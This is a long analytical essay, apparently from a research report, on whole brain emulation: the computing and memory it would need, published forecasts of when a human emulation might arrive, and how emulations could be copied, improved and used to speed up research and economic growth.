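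Lu and colleagues estimated connections from brain scans at a resolution of three millimetres. They then adjusted their model until it resembled a person's fMRI scans, which measure blood flow rather than spikes. The match was good (a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex), but a three-millimetre cube of brain contains many neurons, and very different wiring could produce the same blood flow.

Lu's model was simple enough to fit on 14,012 GPUs. Each had 16 gigabytes of memory, for a total of about 224 terabytes, or less than 5 bytes per synapse. The model also had less than a third of the synapses in the memo's estimate. Even so, one second of brain activity took one to two minutes to compute. At that speed, an emulation would need three to six weeks to complete an eight-hour working day.

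Rodent models have fewer neurons but much more detail. The Blue Brain Project's model of rat cortex has 4.2 million neurons, each with many compartments, and 14.2 billion synapses. In late 2025, researchers in Japan and at the Allen Institute simulated a whole mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer, with about 9 million detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses. The whole mouse brain has about eight times as many neurons, most of them in the cerebellum.

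### Running faster than real time

A slower emulation needs less computing power, and Sandberg assumes that the requirement falls in proportion to speed. A project with a tenth of the computing power needed for human speed could then run an emulation at a tenth of that speed. The amount of memory needed doesn't fall, because a slow emulation has just as many synapses, but the memory could be slower and cheaper.

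Going faster is harder. The model advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and each step depends on the one before. To run N times faster than a living brain, the computer has to complete every step, including communication between chips, in:

100 ÷ N microseconds

With 20,000 chips, each one handles about 4.3 million neurons. By the memo's calculation, updating them takes about 11 microseconds, even with numbers stored in fewer bits. At five times real time, a simulation step can last 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 microseconds for everything else. At ten times real time, a step can last only 10 microseconds, so the chips would be too slow for the updates alone.

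More chips would reduce the work each one does, but they wouldn't make messages travel faster. At 100 times real time, a step lasts one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to go from one chip to another and back. This limit may be less strict in practice, because real spikes often take a millisecond or more to reach distant neurons, so chips that hold different parts of the brain could exchange messages every few steps.

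The memo concludes that an emulation could run at up to about five times human speed. That figure accounts for the time needed to update neurons, but apparently not for the rate at which data must be read from memory, which rises in proportion to the emulation's speed. At 10 to 30 per cent of their top memory-reading speed, 20,000 H100s can read 6 to 18 petabytes a second. An emulation with 40 per cent of its synapses removed would need about 6 petabytes a second to run in real time if its neurons fired once a second, so it could run at one to three times human speed, or slower if its neurons fired more often. Lu's much simpler model would have to run at least 65 times faster than it does now to keep up with a living brain.

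Different hardware could raise these limits. Neuromorphic chips, designed to imitate networks of neurons, do most of their computing only when spikes arrive. The largest system in the survey, Intel's Hala Point, has room for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. That is far more neurons than a mouse brain contains, but slightly fewer synapses. Holding a human brain's synapses would take about 1,300 of these machines, with fast links between all of them.

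## When might the first human-level emulation arrive?

If a human brain can be emulated at all, the best guess for the first emulation is the second half of this century. The earliest published forecast, the late 2040s, comes from Schons, who led the 2025 survey of the field. The latest, about 2125, comes from a poll of neuroscientists in *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025). Forecasts from Sandberg's 2014 model and from volunteers on the forecasting website Metaculus (*When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?*, 2019) fall in between.

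| Forecast | Made in | Method | First human emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schons, optimistic | 2025–26 | Interviews and cost trends | late 2040s |
| Schons, conservative | 2025 | The same, allowing for delays | late 2060s to late 2090s |
| Sandberg | 2014 | 100,000 simulated futures | 2064 |
| Metaculus | October 2025 | 173 forecasters | November 2073 |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | 2024 | Survey of 312 neuroscientists | about 2125 |

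Nobody has emulated even an insect yet, so none of these forecasters has a record of success, and their dates can be no more reliable than their assumptions.

### Sandberg's model

Sandberg assumes that an emulation needs enough computing power, a way to scan a whole brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. It arrives when the slowest of these is ready:

arrival date = latest of (computing date, scanning date, neuroscience date)

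His program draws all three dates at random, 100,000 times. For computing, it picks a level of biological detail, a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a future path for the price of computing. The computing date is the first year that budget buys enough computing power to run one emulation in real time.

The program first picks a year in the three decades after 2014 for large-scale research on scanning and neuroscience to begin. Scanning then takes ten years, give or take ten, by analogy with the Human Genome Project. The neuroscience delay varies much more, with a standard deviation of 30 years, because nobody can tell in advance what kind of problem the neuroscience will be.

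Suppose in one run research begins in 2030, scanning is ready in 2042, computing in 2050 and neuroscience in 2065. The emulation arrives in 2065, and having scanning ready sooner would not change that date. Early dates are also unlikely because every requirement must be met. If each of three independent requirements had an even chance of being ready by 2050, the chance of having all three by then would be one in eight.

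In 20 per cent of the runs, computing never becomes cheap enough and no emulation arrives. Among the remaining runs, 2.4 per cent produce an emulation before 2040, a quarter before 2053, half before 2064 and three quarters before 2080. Across all runs, the chance of an emulation by 2064 is 40 per cent, and the median arrival date is in the early 2070s.

The dates depend heavily on how the price of computing changes. Sandberg fits an S-shaped curve to past prices, which assumes that progress eventually levels off, but the data barely constrain the level at which this happens. His 90 per cent range for computing per dollar in 2100 spans a factor of about 10^37. The top of that range is physically absurd, since one dollar would have to buy about three trillion kilograms of a computer that stores a bit in every atom. He also tries a different set of price data and a curve that never levels off.

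| Computing trend | Median of successful runs | Middle half of successful runs | Runs that never succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, main data | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% |
| S-curve, older data | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% |
| Steady exponential growth | 2115 | 2101–2129 | none in principle |

The older data give the earliest median, but most runs that use them fail. The exponential curve gives a late date because it follows the slow long-term trend and reflects little of the faster progress after 2000.

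Computing is the last requirement to arrive in 56 per cent of the main model's successful runs, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. Schons expects demand from AI to drive the necessary advances in computing, and thinks the shortage of biological data will cause the delay. He is probably right if modelling each neuron as a few compartments is detailed enough, since tens of thousands of today's chips could hold such a model. If an emulation has to include the chemistry inside each neuron, computing could still delay it for decades.

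Sandberg warns readers to be very skeptical of his predictions, because the model mostly combines his own guesses. Its main value is that anyone can change a guess and see how the predicted date shifts.

Other writers sometimes attribute the 2064 figure to the wrong source. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, credit the 2008 roadmap with a chance of about 50 per cent by 2064. The number almost certainly comes from Sandberg's 2014 paper, which takes its levels of detail from the roadmap. (Language models drafted most of the 2026 report, and human researchers then checked it.)

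### One species at a time

Schons bases his dates on dozens of conversations with experts and on trends in the technology. The table combines his October 2025 guide with his January 2026 essay for Asimov Press.

| | Optimistic date | Conservative date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly or larval fish | 2029–2034 | none given | about $100 million |
| Mouse | mid-2030s | mid-2040s to mid-2050s | about $1 billion |
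| Human | late 2040s | late 2060s to late 2090s | tens of billions of dollars |

The dates for mouse and human emulations assume that an emulation of a small animal succeeds first. The optimistic dates also assume generous funding and no major setbacks. Schons says the costs could easily be ten times higher.

His optimistic date for a human emulation, the late 2040s, requires costs to fall very quickly. He estimates that a human brain is about 1,000 times as big a job as a mouse brain, so costs would have to halve ten times to make up the difference. If they halve every two years, as under Moore's law, that takes 20 years, and a mouse emulation in the mid-2030s would lead to a human one in the mid-2050s. Meeting the earlier date would require costs to halve about every 16 months. The cost of DNA sequencing has fallen faster than that, but many of the tools that make mice easier to study,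 such as genetic engineering and invasive recording, are off limits or very restricted in people.

A mouse emulation in the 2030s depends on researchers learning to predict what neurons do from their structure and molecules, which may not work. Recording the activity of every neuron instead would take too long at the current pace of progress. The largest optical recordings follow about a million neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Recording a whole mouse brain 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements a second, 700 times as many. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, recording capacity has grown about 100-fold since 2008. At that pace, another 700-fold increase would take about 24 years, until roughly 2050, even if researchers found a way to see deep into the brain.

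The first human emulation in Schons's forecast would combine data from many people and lack any individual's memories and personality. It might also have no language or education, since those depend on changes to particular synapses. If its plasticity worked, it could perhaps learn as a child does, but that could take years. A human-level emulation might therefore arrive well after the date in the table.

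The Allen Institute said in a May 2026 article that human emulation was "likely a few decades away". This adds little independent support, because the article describes the survey that Schons led and quotes an Allen Institute researcher who helped write the survey.

### Neuroscientists and forecasters

Most neuroscientists seem to expect a much longer wait. In the poll that Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues ran from August to October 2024, the median predicted dates were about 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for a human. The gap between mouse and human is about 60 years, compared with about 13 in Schons's optimistic forecast.

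The poll covered both specialists in how the brain stores memories and people who had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference. Only 12 per cent of the specialists and 7 per cent of the conference group responded, though the researchers offered them $75 and $20 respectively. About a quarter of those who started didn't finish. The results may not represent the field, though it isn't obvious whether optimists or sceptics would be more likely to reply.

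The questions may also have led people to give later dates. The survey was mainly about memory, and it presented emulation as a way to prove that a preserved brain still holds its memories. Emulating a particular brain with its memories is harder than building the generic brain that Schons has in mind.

Part of this disagreement should be settled within ten years. The median neuroscientist didn't expect even a worm emulation until about 2045, more than a decade after Schons's latest date for a fly. The comparison isn't perfect, because worm neurons are unusually hard to record. Still, a convincing fly emulation by 2034 would be a good reason to move the later forecasts earlier, and the lack of one would count against Schons's forecast.

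Metaculus forecasters are closer to Sandberg. On a question that drew fewer forecasters, 41 of them expect an hour of the first emulation's experience to cost about $7,600, with a range from $138 to $381,000. That is about a fifth of the price of renting 20,000 H100s for an hour today, yet computing prices would fall more than ten-million-fold by 2073 if they halved every two years. Unless these forecasters expect very slow hardware progress, they must think an emulation will need far more detail than the five-compartment model.

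On the related question *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route*, Metaculus gives emulation a 1 per cent chance of reaching human-level digital intelligence before other kinds of AI. To count, the emulated human must be functioning, lasting and sane.

### Eon's mouse

Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly, has a much earlier target. According to The Decoder, it said in March 2026 that it planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years, with a human brain as its long-term goal.

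The time needed to map the wiring seems enough to rule out a mouse emulation by March 2028. The US programme BRAIN CONNECTS aims to scan only about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028, and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. The fastest plan that Schons mentions, from people behind E11 Bio's barcoding, would take about three years, so a project started on the day of Eon's announcement would finish its map in 2029. Eon could build a mouse-sized model sooner by estimating the connections, as Lu and colleagues did for the human brain, but it wouldn't meet even the minimum conditions for an emulation, because its wiring wouldn't come from a real mouse.

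The company also doesn't have a finished fly emulation to scale up from. After a burst of hobbyist demonstrations in September 2026, Mineault examined the available code and concluded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that nobody had uploaded a fly. The model that appeared to play the video game Beat Saber had learned one song and couldn't play others.

### Earlier predictions

Emulation projects have missed their target dates before. The Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005, set out to simulate a rodent brain. In 2009 its founder, Henry Markram, told the TEDGlobal conference that scientists could build a human brain within ten years. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which had related goals, began in 2013 with roughly €1 billion to spend over a decade. It ended in 2023 without emulating even a mouse brain. Blue Brain's model of rat cortex contains only about 2 per cent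 as many neurons as a whole rat brain, according to Schons's figures.

These projects had powerful computers but little of the data that an accurate model needs. When Blue Brain began, the only complete connectome was the worm's. Modellers still have to guess most of the connections in a rodent brain. Detailed neuron models make the problem worse, because each neuron can have 50,000 adjustable settings and many combinations fit the same recordings. Running a bigger model on a faster computer doesn't make these guesses more accurate.

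Ray Kurzweil also relied heavily on hardware. In 2005 he predicted that brain emulation would make artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, possible by the 2020s or 2030s, according to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022). He thought 10^16 calculations a second would be enough to match every brain region's function. El Capitan is about 170 times faster than that. Kurzweil's deadline hasn't passed, but computers this fast haven't yet led to an emulation.

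In the expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), one researcher cited the Human Brain Project as a reason not to expect emulation soon. Schons replies that people who dwell on these failures overlook two decades of progress, including the first insect connectomes. His objection is reasonable, because current plans start with the data that Blue Brain lacked. But people who give early dates are still often seeking support for the work, as Markram was.

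More modest predictions have done better so far. In *The case for emulating insect brains*, Collins (2018) thought that an insect emulation could be achievable within 20 years, by 2038, and that a human one was not yet feasible. Researchers have since completed two connectomes of adult flies.

### People and money

Every projected date also depends on how many people work on the problem. Asimov Press puts the number at a few hundred worldwide, in scattered academic labs. OpenWorm lists about 125 contributors after more than a decade, MICrONS about 100 and the FlyWire consortium about 300. The Human Genome Project involved thousands of scientists, and the James Webb Space Telescope more than 10,000 people.

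Working in separate labs slows the research too. Stephen Larson, who used to lead OpenWorm, said in 2021 that the project relied on other scientists' data and had no say in what they collected next. Schons wants a central "brain fab" that would record, scan and model brains in one place. Staffing it would still take time, because many of the skills take years of lab practice.

He lists three pieces of work that should come before any attempt at a human brain.

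| Step | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Emulate a fly or larval fish | 3–8 years | about $100 million |
| Trace neurons without human proofreaders | 3–5 years | $5–50 million |
| Test whether structure can predict activity | 2–10 years | $50–100 million |

Together these would cost $155–250 million, which is small by the standards of big science. But a funder who gave $10 million a year would need ten years to pay for the fly alone, longer than the period Schons's forecast covers. The third step could take until about 2035, by which time a mouse emulation would already be working in his optimistic forecast.

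A human emulation would cost tens of billions of dollars. That is several times what the world spent on basic neuroscience in the past ten years, which Schons estimates at about $8 billion, not counting medical research. Governments have paid for projects of about $10 billion, but usually after smaller versions had worked.

Donors worried about the risks of AI might seem a natural source of money. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that spending on emulation before AI reaches human level is probably not cost-effective for them. (AI could also speed up the research, although Schons doubts that it will shorten every step, since much of the work involves handling tissue.)

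### What if scanning became much cheaper?

If scanning costs fell much faster, a human connectome would be finished decades sooner, but the first human-level emulation might arrive only slightly sooner.

Mapping a rodent neuron costs about $1,000 today. At $0.10 per neuron, a human connectome would cost $8.6 billion, similar to past megaprojects. Reaching that price would take a 10,000-fold reduction, or about 13 halvings. Between 1986 and 2025, the cost per neuron fell 165-fold, an average of one halving every 5.3 years.

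| How fast the cost falls | Time to halve | Year it reaches $0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate since 1986 | 5.3 years | about 2095 |
| Moore's law | 2 years | about 2052 |
| Ten times the average since 1986 | about 6 months | about 2032 |

The average rate of cost reduction since 1986 is probably too pessimistic a guide to future progress. If PATHFINDER's reported 84-fold gain in proofreading speed cut the total cost by the same factor, it would equal 34 years of progress at that rate.

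In Sandberg's model, though, scanning is the last requirement to arrive in only 8 per cent of successful runs. Even if a perfect scanner appeared tomorrow, the other 92 per cent would produce an emulation on the same date. The share of successful runs that finish by any given year could therefore rise by at most 8 percentage points, which would bring the median forward from 2064 to about 2060.

That probably understates the benefit, because the model treats scanning and neuroscience as separate once research has begun. Sandberg suggests linking them, since good scans should speed up neuroscience. If labs could afford to map hundreds of brains whose activity they had already recorded, they might learn much sooner how structure determines activity. A tenfold larger computing budget might help more directly. In runs where computing is the last requirement to be met, it would save almost seven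 years if computing power per dollar doubled every two years. A project willing to run its first emulation at a tenth of human speed would save the same amount of time without the larger budget.

### It may never work

Sandberg assumes that brains are computable and that a scan can capture everything that matters, so his 20 per cent failure rate covers only cases in which computing never becomes cheap enough.

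The median neuroscientist surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues gave only about a 40 per cent probability that anyone could create an emulation from the structure of a preserved brain, even in theory. Applying that probability to Sandberg's model cuts the chance of a human emulation by 2064 from 40 per cent to 16 per cent. This is only a rough guide to how much feasibility matters, because the survey and the model use very different methods.

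Respondents were also sharply split, which the average does not show. When the researchers asked how likely it was that a well-preserved brain would retain enough information to decode at least some memories, answers clustered around 75 per cent and 10 per cent. About a third of respondents said that even a perfect static map, down to individual molecules, could not reveal a specific memory.

Of the respondents, 46.5 per cent thought that reading a memory might also require recordings of brain activity. That would be a serious problem for human emulation if the recordings had to come from the brain being emulated. Schons thinks that recording every neuron in a human brain is centuries away, if it is possible at all.

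Surgeons sometimes cool patients so deeply that activity across the brain stops, yet the patients keep their long-term memories when they recover. This suggests that memories are stored in some physical structure and don't depend on continuous activity. Researchers would still need recordings of brain activity to learn how to interpret that structure, but they could make them in brains other than the one being emulated. The remaining risk is that the structure includes molecular details that scanners miss or preservation destroys. *Replication Ethics* (2017) notes that nobody knows whether a description in terms of neurons and synapses is enough to explain how a human brain works.

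According to *Biostasis*, some critics think ordinary computers are unsuitable for emulation because an emulation's parts must physically interact as a brain's do, which might require neuromorphic chips. This objection is mainly about whether an emulation would have experiences. Even if it is correct, an emulation on ordinary computers might still do a person's work.

A project could also succeed by some definitions without producing anything useful. Schons notes that today's brain models can become chaotic unless somebody intervenes. A human emulation that held a sensible conversation for an hour before its activity became unstable would be a remarkable achievement, but it couldn't do the sustained work that a job requires.

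## Why might emulations be easier to improve than to create?

Once a human emulation runs, its owners have a program they can copy, edit and test without handling brain tissue. This is Bostrom's main reason for expecting recalcitrance, the difficulty of further improvement, to fall sharply at that point.

The argument is strong for gains from running more copies, but weaker for gains in how well an emulation thinks, because programmers would have to change a mind they don't understand.

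### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom thinks that going beyond human level is not necessarily harder than reaching it, even though it starts from a higher point, because the two steps involve different kinds of work. Reaching human level requires new scanning technology, software to interpret the images and perhaps an industrial plant with hundreds of fast scanners. Going further is mostly a software problem.

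He suggests several ways to improve a working emulation:

- make its code more efficient;
- find simpler models of neurons that still do the same job;
- add neurons in chosen areas of the cortex;
- scan more people, with different or better skills;
- find new ways to organise workers who can be copied, reset and run at different speeds;
- let a fast emulation build up knowledge and skills.

The owners can also buy more computers. At first, twice the money buys twice as many machines, and so twice as many copies. Bostrom thinks custom chips might add another 10- to 100-fold gain, and cites a study of climate modelling in which such chips cut costs 24- to 34-fold. New chip factories would help too, but they take years to build.

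Schons expects the first human emulation to cost tens of billions of dollars. A second copy needs only a computer, and renting 20,000 H100s at $2 an hour each costs about $350 million a year. By this rough comparison, a company could double the amount of the same labour for about a hundredth of the cost of the first emulation, but neither copy would be more intelligent as a result.

### Which technology comes last?

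The size of the fall depends on whether scanning, translation or computing is the last to be ready. If computing is ready long before the others, there will be a hardware overhang, meaning far more computing power will exist than the first working program needs.

The idea comes from a debate about whether cheap computers will soon lead to human-level AI. Shulman and Sandberg examine that claim in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), and Sandberg summarises their reply in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If the software is easy to write, the first human-level AI will arrive when computers can barely run it. There will be little spare capacity for more copies, so growth will depend on the supply of new hardware. If the software is hard to write, computers will keep improving while programmers are still working on it, and the first working program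 can run in many copies at once.

Sandberg adds that the same could happen with emulations if neuroscience causes the delay. Suppose the price of computing halves every T years, and the emulation arrives d years after a given budget could first have paid for one copy. On arrival, the same budget buys:

number of copies = 2^(d/T)

In the earlier example from Sandberg's model, computing was ready in 2050 and neuroscience in 2065. If prices halve every two years, the budget buys about 180 copies in 2065. If they halve every four years, it buys about 13. If memory speed were the limit, improving about 1.6-fold every two years, and the price per chip stayed the same, the budget would buy about 34.

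| Last to be ready | Cost of computing on arrival | What the owners can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Low | Run many copies of one person, and scan others with the new plant |
| Translation | Low | Run many copies, perhaps of several people whose scans are already in storage |
| Computing | High | Run one copy, perhaps slowly, and add more as chips get cheaper |

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson expected a sharp transition to a world dominated by uploads, partly because copying them would be fast and cheap. A sharp transition fits the first two rows much better than the third. If computing came last, a project might start with an emulation that runs at a tenth of human speed and wait years for a faster one. Its engineers would also have less waste left to remove, because they would already have worked hard on efficiency to get the first emulation running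 sooner.

Current evidence suggests that computing will be ready before scanning and neuroscience, if modelling each neuron as a few compartments is enough. The Colossus cluster already has more H100s than are needed to hold such a model's synapses in memory. The largest human brain sample imaged in enough detail to show synapses is a cubic millimetre, and nobody knows the rules by which synapses change over days.

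Translation seems the most likely to come last. A well-funded project can speed up scanning by buying more microscopes, but it can't speed up experiments on learning nearly as much. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, each batch of lab-grown neurons needs one to three months to mature before experiments on it can start. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg similarly doubts that 10,000 people working on AI for one year could beat 1,000 working for ten. The memo on emulation and AI leaves open whether scanning or the neuron rules will cause the longer delay.

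In Sandberg's 2014 model, by contrast, computing was the last requirement to be met in 56 per cent of successful runs. The disagreement is mostly about how much biological detail an emulation needs. If it has to track chemical concentrations inside neurons, at about 10^25 FLOP/s, one copy would need nearly six million machines like El Capitan. Computing would then come last and progress would be gradual, even if the first emulation arrived very late. Sandberg writes that it is hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth transition to superhuman AI. The case is easy to make for emulations, because emulating a brain may take far more computing than anyone can afford for decades.

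Even in a large overhang, the computers would already be in use. AI companies compete for chips, and Bostrom expects investors to bid up the price of computing until running one more copy of an emulation costs about as much as that copy earns. A company with the only working emulation could profit more, because nobody else would be bidding for chips to run one.

### Faster code and simpler neurons

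More efficient code could matter a great deal if the first team has computing power to waste. Suppose its program updates every synapse at every step and uses a million H100s. By the memo's estimate, updating synapses only when spikes reach them would make the whole simulation 10 to 50 times faster in practice. At the top of that range, the same chips could do the arithmetic for 50 emulations, but they could hold only 16 in memory unless the programmers also compressed the data.

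Programmers already know about this method, so they don't need a human emulation to discover it, and they could perfect the code on a mouse emulation. A team would skip the saving only if computing were so cheap that nobody bothered, or if the team were in a great hurry to get the first emulation running.

Simplifying the neuron models is more likely to become easier once the first emulation works. Researchers could simplify one type of neuron in a copy, give the copy and the original the same tasks, and compare the results. Because brains are chaotic, even two unaltered copies would behave differently, so researchers would have to check whether the altered copy differed from the original by more than that.

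A neuron with several compartments needs about 100 times as much computing as a point neuron, according to the memo. But synapses take up most of the memory, so simplifying the neurons wouldn't let many more emulations fit on the same chips. It would mainly make each emulation run faster, up to the limit set by how quickly the chips can read memory.

A more radical approach, which AI researchers call distillation, is to train an artificial neural network to replace part of the emulation. The emulation would supply a record of every spike entering and leaving a brain region, which no laboratory can get from a living person. According to the memo, a network could probably learn to reproduce the next few seconds of a person's behaviour at a reasonable cost. The memo expresses much less confidence that a network could learn how thoughts and beliefs develop over months, because the training data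 might have to come from emulations that had run for months or years.

A distilled mind would be partly a simulation but could still be useful. Bostrom counts more fundamental redesigns like this as AI research, and they would need much more understanding than the changes on his list.

### Adding neurons

If a simple change could make people cleverer without drawbacks, evolution would probably have found it. But a larger brain would be harder to fit through the birth canal, use more energy, need more cooling and weigh more. Bostrom points out that a digital brain avoids most of these drawbacks. Adding neurons is therefore more likely to improve an emulation than a change that evolution could have made without drawbacks.

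The difficulty in adding neurons to an emulation is connecting them. Increasing the number of neurons in a human brain by 1 per cent would add 860 million. With about 2,000 synapses each, they would need 1.7 trillion new connections, and somebody would have to choose a target and a strength for every one. Random connections would probably add noise. Duplicating existing neurons would strengthen existing signals without adding knowledge.

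A better plan might be to connect the new neurons weakly and let the emulation learn to use them through plasticity. A child's brain builds its abilities in a somewhat similar way, over many years. This would only work if the model's learning rules were accurate, and programmers would have to wait to find out whether the extra neurons had helped.

Waiting to see whether a change works is expensive. If judging a change takes a year of experience, one trial at human speed costs about $350 million in rented chips. At five times human speed, near the top of current estimates, the trial would take ten weeks and cost $70 million. Testing 100 changes at once at that speed would cost $7 billion and occupy two million H100s. Researchers could drop obvious failures early, and cheaper computing would lower the price but not shorten the ten weeks.

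They could also miss harmful side effects. Changing a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. The memo uses such cases to argue that making somebody much cleverer would be a far larger intervention, with effects that are very hard to interpret. An altered emulation might do better on a mathematics test but turn out weeks later to have stopped learning properly.

Unlike today's brain surgeons and drug companies, programmers could observe every neuron in an emulation and undo any change, so a careless experiment would do less harm to the project. They would still have to work out which of the many possible changes to try, so I would not call improving emulations an easy software problem.

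### Scanning more people

A company that wants an emulation with different skills could use the equipment built for the first brain to scan someone who already has them, so it may not need to edit a mind.

The memo estimates that 16,000 fast light microscopes could scan a human brain in a year. Its equipment lasts three to five years. If the microscopes work for four years:

16,000 microscopes × 4 years = 64,000 microscope-years

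64,000 ÷ 16,000 microscope-years per brain = 4 brains

The parts for the microscopes would cost $1–2 billion, or $250–500 million for each of the four brains. Other costs divide less neatly.

| Cost | First brain | Each later brain |
|---|---|---|
| Microscope parts | $1–2 billion | Nothing until the machines wear out |
| Laboratory staff | 1,000–2,000 people for a year | About the same |
| Experiments to find the neuron rules | $100 million to $10 billion | Little, if people differ mainly in their wiring |
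| Trial scans on mice | At least several months | Few or none |

The neuron rules may be the most valuable thing to reuse. According to the memo, most differences between people probably lie in their wiring, so a team could apply largely the same rules to the second person it emulates, though it might need new experiments to account for genetic differences. The tracing software should also be reusable, and should improve as it processes more brains.

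The saving on microscopes could easily disappear, even if somebody manages to build such fast ones. If each brain needs four rounds of staining and imaging, the first brain uses up all 64,000 microscope-years, so the plant wears out just as it finishes. Electron microscopes would be worse, since 16,000 of them would need almost 12 years to scan one brain.

The company would also need volunteers. Scanning destroys the brain, so few brilliant physicists in their prime are likely to agree. People who are close to death or have arranged to have their brains preserved might, but the company couldn't count on finding every skill it wanted among them.

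It could instead train a copy of someone it had already scanned. Ten years of training would take two years at five times human speed and cost about $700 million in chips. A second scan would take about a year and might cost a similar amount, including wages. So new scans would be worthwhile when emulations run only slightly faster than people. If emulations could run at 100 times human speed, the same training would take five weeks, and scanning someone else would rarely be worthwhile.

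### Workers who can be copied and reset

A company could duplicate an emulated worker in the middle of a project. Suppose an emulated engineer has spent three months learning the details of a faulty design. The company could save a copy of her, start ten copies the next morning and ask each to try a different repair. All ten would already know the design, so nobody would have to brief them. If one repair went badly, the company could start again from the saved copy.

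These methods require no knowledge of how the engineer's mind works. They might even compensate for an emulation's flaws. A model whose synapses became unstable after two days couldn't hold a normal job, but it could do many one-day tasks if its owners reset it every night.

Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. A copy might accept being deleted at the end of the day if it cares more about the shared project than about its own survival. The group could then act with much less of the conflict that slows human organisations.

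Ordinary people might not react this way after being copied. A person who agreed to be scanned might still object to being deleted, and ten copies who started the day with the same aims could disagree by the evening. Employers could select people who cope well, but only from those they had scanned.

Copies also can't directly combine what they learn. Bostrom thinks later digital minds might exchange memories as files, but he rules this out for the first emulations because two brains don't store knowledge in a common format. Even copies of one brain would begin to differ as they learned. If ten copies of an engineer each made a useful discovery, they would have to explain their discoveries to one another in words. Resetting a copy to get a fresh worker would erase what she had learned.

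Better management still seems the safest prediction on Bostrom's list, but its value depends on how many emulations there are to manage. Using 1 per cent of today's chips, we could run only about 16, which is enough for a good engineering team but not for a new kind of economy.

### Learning faster

An emulation running at five times human speed could finish a four-year degree in less than ten months. It could keep up with new research in several fields, while a person has time for only one. It would have this advantage in reading and calculation as soon as it ran faster than a person. Practical skills that involve laboratory equipment or other people would take longer to learn, because the equipment and people would still move at their usual pace.

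Bostrom expects some AI systems to improve suddenly when they become able to read everything people have written. This applies less to emulations, because an educated adult can already read and has mainly lacked the time. A generic emulation of the kind Schons expects might have to grow up first. Even at five times human speed, the equivalent of an 18-year upbringing would take more than three and a half years.

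An emulation would also inherit human limits on memory. People can keep only about four or five items in mind at once, and running faster doesn't raise that number. Long-term memory is limited too, although nobody knows whether a normal lifetime comes close to filling it. One estimate, based on how quickly people learn and forget, is that an adult stores about a billion bits (125 megabytes). An emulation that studied for several subjective lifetimes might start to lose old knowledge as fast as it learned new things.

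According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson believes emulated minds would grow less flexible with experience until they could no longer learn new skills that earned enough to cover their running costs. An emulation running at five times human speed would complete a 40-year career in eight years. Its owners could go back to a younger saved copy, but that copy would have to relearn everything learned since it was saved.

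### Would the easy gains already be gone?

In *Superintelligence 6*, part of Katja Grace's online reading group on Bostrom's book, a commenter asks why so many easy improvements would remain at human level. If a machine can read very quickly, its makers would surely have let it read the internet while it was still fairly stupid. If more hardware is cheap and useful, they would already have bought it. The commenter expects a project to use every improvement it can find on the way to human level, so further progress would not suddenly become easier afterwards.

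Another participant replies that some resources may be useless below a certain level of ability, as a library is to a machine that can't read. The participant admits that somebody would then have to explain why the ability appears so suddenly.

A good reason why emulations might be easier to improve than to create is that their builders copy a finished design, and the copy may be worth little until enough of it works. Nobody would pay for a thousand copies of a human emulation that couldn't hold a conversation, or try to train one as a chemist. The objection is therefore much weaker for emulation than for AI, though it applies to some of the gains.

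| Gain | Could earlier work use it up? |
|---|---|
| Faster code | Mostly, on emulations of mice and other animals |
| Simpler neuron models | Partly, though human thought may need different details |
| Extra neurons | Partly, but only a human emulation can show the effect on human reasoning |
| Scans of other people | Partly, if scans pile up while translation is unfinished |
| Copying and resetting workers | No, because there are no workers to copy |
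| Fast learning of human skills | No, for the same reason |

According to another comment in the same discussion, improving an emulation may look easier than building one only because nobody has listed the difficulties. Researchers have divided the work of building an emulation into dozens of separate problems, from staining tissue to estimating synapse strengths, but they have hardly begun to do this for improving one. Bostrom lists "Add neurons to the cortex" as a single item, for example, though wiring, training and testing those neurons are separate problems. This doubt doesn't apply to copying emulations, since computers copy files every day.

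Partial understanding of the brain could also make the change less abrupt. A commenter in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* argues that there is a continuum between copying a brain in detail and learning useful principles from it. As neuroscientists learn more, they may find ways to run emulations on less hardware, or build some human abilities into other programs. A decade of work on mouse emulations would probably reduce the hardware needed for the first human emulation, leaving fewer easy ways to reduce it further.

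## How much could emulations speed up research and growth?

At today's prices, emulations would hardly speed up research or growth. The chips to run one human emulation would cost about $600 million, and the first few copies would add little to the work of existing researchers. If that cost fell a few hundredfold, companies could profit from copying workers, and emulated researchers could outnumber human ones. Hanson thinks the economy might then double in weeks. Some work would stay slow, because faster thinking doesn't make cells grow faster or chip factories quicker to build.

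### The feedback loop

Suppose a company has emulated one of its engineers and runs 100 copies of her on two million chips. The copies work on reducing the number of chips each emulation needs, and after a year they have halved it. The same two million chips can now run 200 copies, which start work on the next halving.

The first halving took 100 years of labour. The pace after that depends on how much labour the later ones take.

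| Labour for each new halving | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the last | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Twice the last | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Three times the last | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months |

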